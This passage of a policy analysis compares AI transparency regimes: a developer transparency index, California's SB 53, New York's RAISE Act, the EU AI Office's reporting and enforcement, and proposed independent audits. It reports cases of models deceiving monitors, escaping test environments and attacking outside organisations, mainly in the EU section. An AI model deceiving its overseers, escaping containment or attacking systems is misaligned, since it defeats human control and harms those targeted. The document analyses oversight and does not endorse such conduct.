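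The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Company participation also fell. Fourteen companies had submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 the researchers approached did so in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six more, which scored about half as high as those the companies wrote themselves. Part of the gap exists because outsiders can't find facts that a company has never published. But the six companies also seem to have been less open. On six indicators that anyone could check, such as whether the company had released its model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the seven that submitted reports.

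Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, which came third in 2025, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and its energy use. Seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points. Openness probably fell, but the 17-point drop in the average score does not show by how much, because the questions also changed. A regulator that revises its questions every year would have the same problem unless it kept a core set unchanged.

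The scores are also a poor guide to danger. IBM earned its 95 points with a small model that it says cost about $10 million to build, while the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about that computing power. Anthropic has the best grade from the Future of Life Institute but fewer than half the available points here. The few indicators on risk are more useful for judging safety. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

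### Refusals, excuses and the pull of a ranking

Companies gave Wan and colleagues several reasons for declining to take part. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third thought such transparency was inappropriate for a company that serves businesses, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also serve businesses.

Microsoft and Cohere also declined, although both had answered the OECD's questionnaire. They may have preferred open-ended questions that nobody scores, or they may have objected to the index's requests for far more commercial detail. Z.ai did not respond to Wan and colleagues, but it did answer the Future of Life Institute, which gave it a D-.

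Companies that appear in the index also withhold a lot of information. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google was more specific about computing power, arguing that rivals could combine the number of operations with details of a model's architecture and data to work out how Google had built it. Belfield suggests that regulators use the same connection between the figures to check them against each other. Google's argument therefore supports giving the figures to government confidentially more than it supports withholding them from everyone.

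Wan and colleagues reply that companies' choices explain more than any general pressure towards secrecy, because on nearly every topic some company discloses almost everything. IBM and Writer both publish their computing figures, for example, but this only partly answers Google, which has more to lose from imitation. Their reply on security is stronger. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point, and the researchers think this did little or no harm to security.

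A public ranking seems to make some companies more transparent. AI21 Labs went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and IBM gained 31 points in one year. The biggest developers responded less. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked between fourth and eighth in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a humiliating score but see little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking can discourage the worst secrecy among large developers without bringing them close to full disclosure, and companies that don't mind a low score can ignore it.

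In 2025 the researchers also gave companies a sample disclosure for every indicator in the index, and the answers became more specific and easier to compare. Almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the samples. A regulator could also use samples to show how much detail it expects, but it should choose them carefully, because companies are likely to disclose no more than the samples do.

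## The California and New York disclosure laws, 2025

A company that ignored the voluntary questionnaires and scorecards risked only a low grade. California made some answers compulsory with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. New York did the same in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

### The case for disclosure after SB 1047

About two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the bill, proposed an alternative in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, had criticised the bill. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring after losing hope that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. They argued that the public cannot decide how to regulate AI if even many experts do not know what the companies are building.

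Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, even before release. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety case, the argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions if necessary and without needing a regulator's approval. The law would protect whistleblowers, roughly as SB 1047 would have done.

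Both thought disclosure had fewer drawbacks than other kinds of regulation. Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that almost any new rule is likely to worsen the problem in some important way. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, supported the four measures but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith. He also wanted the law to require outside testing.

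The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, was closer to Labenz's position. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own technology but independent parties check their claims. The report called for developers to disclose more about their training data sources, safety practices, security, pre-release testing, and the effects of their models in use.

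The report also suggested a rule for trade secrets. A developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can give more sensitive facts to government in confidence. To apply that rule, an official would need to compare several developers' answers to the same question, because each company has an interest in describing its methods as unique.

In July 2025 Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. The company opposed rigid government standards, arguing that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. It wanted the law to require what leading developers already did voluntarily, so that they could not stop as their models became more powerful. The draft text, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require a public safety framework, a system card for each new model and a public certificate of compliance,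 and would give companies 30 days to correct a violation. Anthropic already published safety frameworks and system cards, so the proposal would have required little change from Anthropic while binding any competitor that did not publish them.

### Who must answer in California

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would be exempt from those duties. Anthropic had suggested an alternative test of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending,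 which would have covered such a company.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Thousands of separate small frauds would not qualify, even if the losses totaled more than $1 billion.

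### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal deployment. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public could therefore spend up to a month relying on a promise the company had already dropped.

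Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, which would have broken this rule if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

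SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only in-house therefore needs no report, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count as deployment.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That exception protects honest mistakes, but it may also require the state to prove what the company knew.

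### What only officials see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

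An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Keeping them confidential protects details of unreleased models, but it leaves the public without even a redacted account of the risks that outsiders are least able to discover themselves.

It is also unclear what the OES will do with the summaries on internal deployment. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and expressly allows it to share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no equivalent provisions for the summaries. An emergency agency may well lack the expertise to judge, for example, whether a developer's monitoring software would catch a deceptive model, so the power to consult federal specialists would matter.

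Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death, injury or a catastrophe. A near miss is reportable only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027 the OES will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies.

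### Whistleblowers and fines

No one has to audit the answers, so employees are the most likely source of evidence that an answer is false. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the whistleblower monthly and inform directors quarterly, except any director the whistleblower accuses.

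If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Legislators removed protection for contractors before the bill passed. Employees outside safety roles can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but that law may not protect them if they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

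SB 53 would not have fully resolved Kokotajlo's situation. In 2024 he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, even though he risked losing shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep the shares. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from warning the authorities, but it doesn't protect employees who warn the press.

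Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. These fines apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

### How a developer may redact a document

SB 53 allows a developer to remove material from a document it must publish only if the removal is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Anthropic's proposal would also have allowed companies to remove "confidential business information", a broader category than trade secrets.

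The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is trying to protect. For example, if a test found that a model could guide a novice through two difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the developer could remove the names of the steps and explain that it had withheld technical details that might help someone make a weapon. It would struggle to justify removing the fact that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, because that fact would not help anyone make a weapon.

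The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years but does not have to send it to anyone. Nobody in government approves the redactions or routinely compares the two versions. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter, because platforms must give regulators the complete report and a reason for each removal. In California, the attorney general would presumably have to obtain the full text through an investigation or a lawsuit, and would first need reason to suspect that the company had hidden something improper.

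A developer can also avoid the redaction rule. It only has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, so it can leave out an awkward result without having to explain a redaction. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but readers who see no gap in the text have little reason to complain.

### New York's version

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went beyond disclosure and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The bill also defined frontier models more narrowly, requiring more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

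Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that the legislature passed the following March. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the requirements shrank after pressure from the technology industry.

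The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten framework topics and the redaction rule. The main terms compare as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
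| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
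| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

California's starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Under New York's law, if a company's engineers find convincing evidence on a Monday morning that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that raises catastrophic risk, the company must report the incident by Thursday morning, even if its own investigation will take weeks longer. In practice, developers active in both states will have to meet New York's deadline.

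New York also gives its regulator more control over confidential reports. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal deployment summaries on a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The clause that exempts the summaries from public records requests refers to the wrong section of the act. A court would probably still read the clause as the legislature intended, because the office must accept the summaries confidentially, but someone may challenge the exemption.

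Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts with the New York office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The scheme is a register rather than a licence, because the office doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. New York omitted California's whistleblower provisions, which are one of the few ways officials might learn of a false answer.

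The two laws are unusually similar, so a developer can largely reuse its California documents in New York, and readers learn little new from the second set. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on the outlines of frontier AI regulation but continuing disagreement on definitions and scope. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

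### What developers still say in their own words

SB 53's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises very little. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The questions that every developer answers in the same form are mostly administrative. They cover the seven basic facts about each model, the date and circumstances of an incident and, in New York, the company's owners and contacts. On more important matters, both laws set the topic and let the developer decide what to write. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and decides when internal use is "extensive" enough to need a review and whether a model has changed enough to require a new public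 report.

For example, one developer could promise that an independent laboratory will test every model for four weeks before release, while another writes only that it consults external experts where appropriate. Both have addressed the use of outside assessors, but the first runs a greater risk of being fined for breaking its own framework.

New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. New York's attorney general could therefore argue that an answer describing only a developer's approach is too vague to comply. But more detailed answers would not necessarily be comparable, because one company might report the length of its outside tests and another the number of testers.

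New York could issue a standard questionnaire without a new act, because its office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's OES has no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the main definitions each year from 2027, but legislators have to enact them.

### How the audit clause disappeared

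SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, included audits in SB 53 too, but delayed them until 2030. The requirement had been removed by the time the Assembly committee considered the bill again on September 11, 2025. The staff analysis lists its removal first among several changes intended "to address opposition concerns".

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not identify who objected to the audits, and it cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

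Other concessions cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million, the figure Anthropic had suggested, to $500 million. Without an auditor, a developer that gives a false answer is less likely to be caught, and the smaller fine means it has less to lose if it is.

Only a duty to disclose remains of the audit clause. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. If it used none, it may say so. New York's amended law has the same provisions and requires no audit, although Bommasani and colleagues had listed New York among the states considering annual audits. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315.

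The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both the California and New York laws as "trust but verify," which seems generous because neither requires anyone to check developers' answers regularly. Whistleblowers may expose some false answers in California. Even a requirement for regular checks starting in 2030 would have given evaluators and accounting firms a reason to start developing methods and training staff.

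### Whether disclosure is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that later drafted a blueprint for federal law, calls SB 53 a good first step but a poor model for Congress. It objects that the law sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. A company could in effect write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which would have required reasonable safeguards. The amended act has no such requirement.

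A company that cares about its reputation is more likely to write something vague than to be so blunt, because journalists, customers and opposing lawyers would quote the sentence. Some developers seem able to tolerate bad publicity, since they refused to answer the Future of Life Institute and received an F. Disclosure alone gives the state no way to make them take precautions.

John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or capability thresholds into a statute. If a law had named a specific benchmark a few years ago, developers might now be spending time on a test that every new model passes.

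The argument from rapid change is weaker against basic duties. A law can require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release without specifying the test, so the requirement would go out of date more slowly. Rapid change also does not explain the lack of an audit. An auditor can check a company's records to see whether it ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately, even if the company changes its methods every few months.

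ARI's complaint about verification is its strongest. Without an audit, the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and ARI expects it to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI's worry that the law will become outdated applies mainly to Congress, which can take years to amend a statute, while California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

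ARI also points out that SB 53 gives authorities no new power to restrict a model in an emergency. A developer that learns of an imminent danger to life must tell an authority within 24 hours, but the law requires nothing more of it unless its own framework promises to reduce the risk.

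## Confidential reports to the European AI Office, 2025 to 2026

California and New York make developers publish most of what they must disclose. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, most of the detail goes instead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises companies making general-purpose AI models. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

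The Act states the duties only briefly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells them out. Outside experts led the drafting of the Code. Companies can sign it to show how they comply, although signing is not conclusive proof that they do. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### Models that pose systemic risk

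The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could therefore do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. In practice, models qualify mainly by computing power, and TechStory puts the threshold at 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

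Every developer that signs the chapter must assess four systemic risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It must also look for others that its model might pose.

### The framework and the Model Report

A signatory's safety framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards that each level would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. In 2024, Palisade Research asked the US Commerce Department to require similar forecasts, without success.

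The company must review its framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons. This is among the most revealing questions in the Code, but the company has to send the review to the AI Office only if the office asks for it.

For each model, the company then writes a Model Report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. For example, a developer that plans to release its first covered model on March 1, 2027 must approve its framework by February 15 and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must submit the Model Report by the day of release, with no redactions except those required by national security law.

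If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, on March 22. Meanwhile, the developer must supply an interim report that justifies the release but need not include the test results. Officials may therefore have no time to study the evidence before the public can use the model. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

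Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

### What the public would see

Developers publish a summary of the framework and of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for publication. A developer that also falls under California's SB 53 has to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, so Europeans may learn more from the Californian document.

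The table rewrites the main contents of a Model Report as questions and shows which answers the published summary must cover.

| Question | Must the public see the answer? |
|---|---|
| How did you build the model, what can it do, and how does it differ from your other models? | No |
| How do you use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models? | No |
| Which versions exist, and how do their risks and safeguards differ? | No |
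| What principles should it follow, and what standing instructions does it receive? | No |
| Why are its risks acceptable, and what would change your mind? | Only the results of the risk assessment, in outline |
| How did you decide to go ahead, and did outsiders influence the decision? | No |
| What did every relevant test find, and how did you run it? | Only the results of the risk assessment, in outline |
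| What do at least five random samples from each test look like? | No |
| How much access and what resources did the testers have? | No |
| What safety measures did you take, and what are their limits? | The measures, in outline |
| Which attackers should your security stop, and how? | The measures, in outline |
| How will you develop the model over the next six months? | No |
| What did outside evaluators report? | No, but evaluators control the publication of their own findings |
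| Have you found new techniques that change the risks? | No |

A developer can publish more than the compulsory summary, and system cards often cover several of these subjects. But a reader who relied only on the summary could not tell how hard the developer had tried to find dangers.

The required random samples help officials interpret the scores. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 80% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. If the samples show that the model refused to answer rather than answering incorrectly, an official would know that the score reflects its safeguards, not its knowledge, and that someone who got around the safeguards might get many more correct answers. Five samples are too few to establish how often the model refuses, but the AI Office can ask for more.

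The question about using models to develop other models covers much of internal deployment, including the use of models already on sale. However, a company must submit a Model Report only when it puts a model on the EU market. If it kept its best model for its own researchers, the AI Office would not receive a report on that model. The office might learn something from the six-month plans in the company's report on an older model.

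Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, whatever risk the model poses, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that in early 2026 the leading commercial developers were giving only broad descriptions of their data, without naming specific sources.

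### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Under the Code, both the developer's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test a model. The outside evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control, and they must have enough access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

A developer may skip outside evaluation in two cases. One is when its model is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model", which the developer must show with benchmark scores and an analysis of how the two models differ. Any model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it was never assessed under the Code, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption is of little use to a developer whose new model is clearly its most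 capable yet.

The other exception applies if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators are in short supply, and METR lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5. But a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard, and only the AI Office receives its explanation.

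After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than a reference model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. The public could learn more from these evaluators than from the official summary, because the evaluators choose what to write.

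Developers must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm, and the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
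| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The Code does not require anyone to publish them, even in an anonymized yearly summary like the one California plans.

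### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright rules overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear on the list of signatories either.

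Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems overstated, since Meta refused and kept operating in Europe, but the Commission did make refusing less attractive.

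### The AI Office's powers

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from its scientific advisers for the first year because it lacked full powers to investigate. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand answers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

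According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient or the scientific advisers raise an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can give officials as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights. Officials can make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case.

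The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 outside experts, bound to confidentiality, advises the office, which has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. The office must also wait for some answers, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

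The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not delay any of these duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name them. The Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security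 Requests* (2026).

A more serious case involves two incidents that became public in July. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

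The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions, and it was still assessing their replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson had said in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

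The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their research properly. If it loses that argument, the five-day reporting deadline may be unenforceable for a cyberattack by a model still in testing, when its developer knows least about what it will do.

### Whether outsiders can judge the regulator

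Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). But according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. Benifei may have been describing what Parliament, rather than the AI Office, knew. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know when the companies' reports arrived or what they contained.

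Outsiders also can't tell whether officials read the Model Reports closely or challenge weak ones, just as outsiders couldn't see how slowly Silicon Valley Bank's examiners followed up on their warnings. An open letter summarised by Uuk says the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

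The argument for confidential reports is that developers tell a regulator things they would never publish. This is plausible for much of the Model Report. Few companies would willingly show competitors their plans for the next six months or a new training technique, and raw samples from a weapons test could help an attacker. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less afraid to report one.

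However, even with confidentiality, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office, which had to follow up with requests backed by fines. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is also much weaker for facts about the Office's own work. The Office could publish how many Model Reports it received, how many came late, how often developers went without an outside evaluator, and how many reports it sent back with questions. These figures would not reveal trade secrets or help anyone build a weapon, and they would let Parliament and the public see whether the Office was checking developers' answers.

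## How a developer's answers can be audited, and the first laws to require it, 2026

The European AI Office can inspect developers itself but has few staff for it. Some American states are turning to private auditors instead. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and in September California enacted two laws that regulate auditors. The Illinois requirement starts in 2028, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under it. A paper that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 gives the fullest description of how such an audit could work. Several of its authors know the work but also stand to gain from it, because they work for organisations that could supply such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

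### Three separate checks

An auditor can check whether a developer's answers are true, whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. Each check needs different evidence. Suppose a framework promises that an independent laboratory will test every new model for four weeks before release, and the developer reports that the laboratory found nothing alarming in its latest model. The auditor can check the report by reading the laboratory's results and asking its staff whether the developer left anything out. The auditor can check the promise by comparing test dates with release dates, which might show that one model was tested for only ten days. Neither check shows whether four weeks is long enough to find a serious danger. Judging that requires someone who knows how dangerous models behave under test and is willing to defend an opinion the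 developer may dislike.

A developer can pass one check and fail another. It might report honestly that it broke its framework, or fully comply with a framework that requires almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They concede that auditors can find little in the law to compare conduct with, because most rules only require a company to have some kind of safety policy. The field also lacks a detailed set of auditing criteria that everyone accepts. For now, an auditor who thinks a framework is inadequate can cite mainly expert opinion, and the developer can cite its own experts in response.

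### The company as a whole

An audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead readers about the company. A developer runs many models, so an auditor might approve the public chatbot and never see an internal research model with wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. Combining safe components can also create a danger, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that chains many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights on poorly guarded servers, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors and recommend auditing the whole company to avoid them.

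The auditor would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. A developer that can't account for a tenth of its computing power may be hiding a model or may not know what its own teams are doing, and either is worth reporting. Interviews can show who has the authority to stop a release and whether anyone has ever used it.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and sabotage. They would also cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which American state laws on catastrophic risk leave out.

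### Access without leaks

An auditor who can only send requests to a model and read its responses has black-box access. With deeper access, the auditor can see the probabilities behind each response, study the model's internal activity, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. To learn the worst that could happen if the model's safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them. Written records matter too, including incident reports, meeting notes and logs of who decided what.

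Developers worry that this much access will expose their secrets. Companies considering a merger have the same worry, so they use a "clean team" that reads the confidential files in isolation and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, with each auditor seeing only one part of the company.

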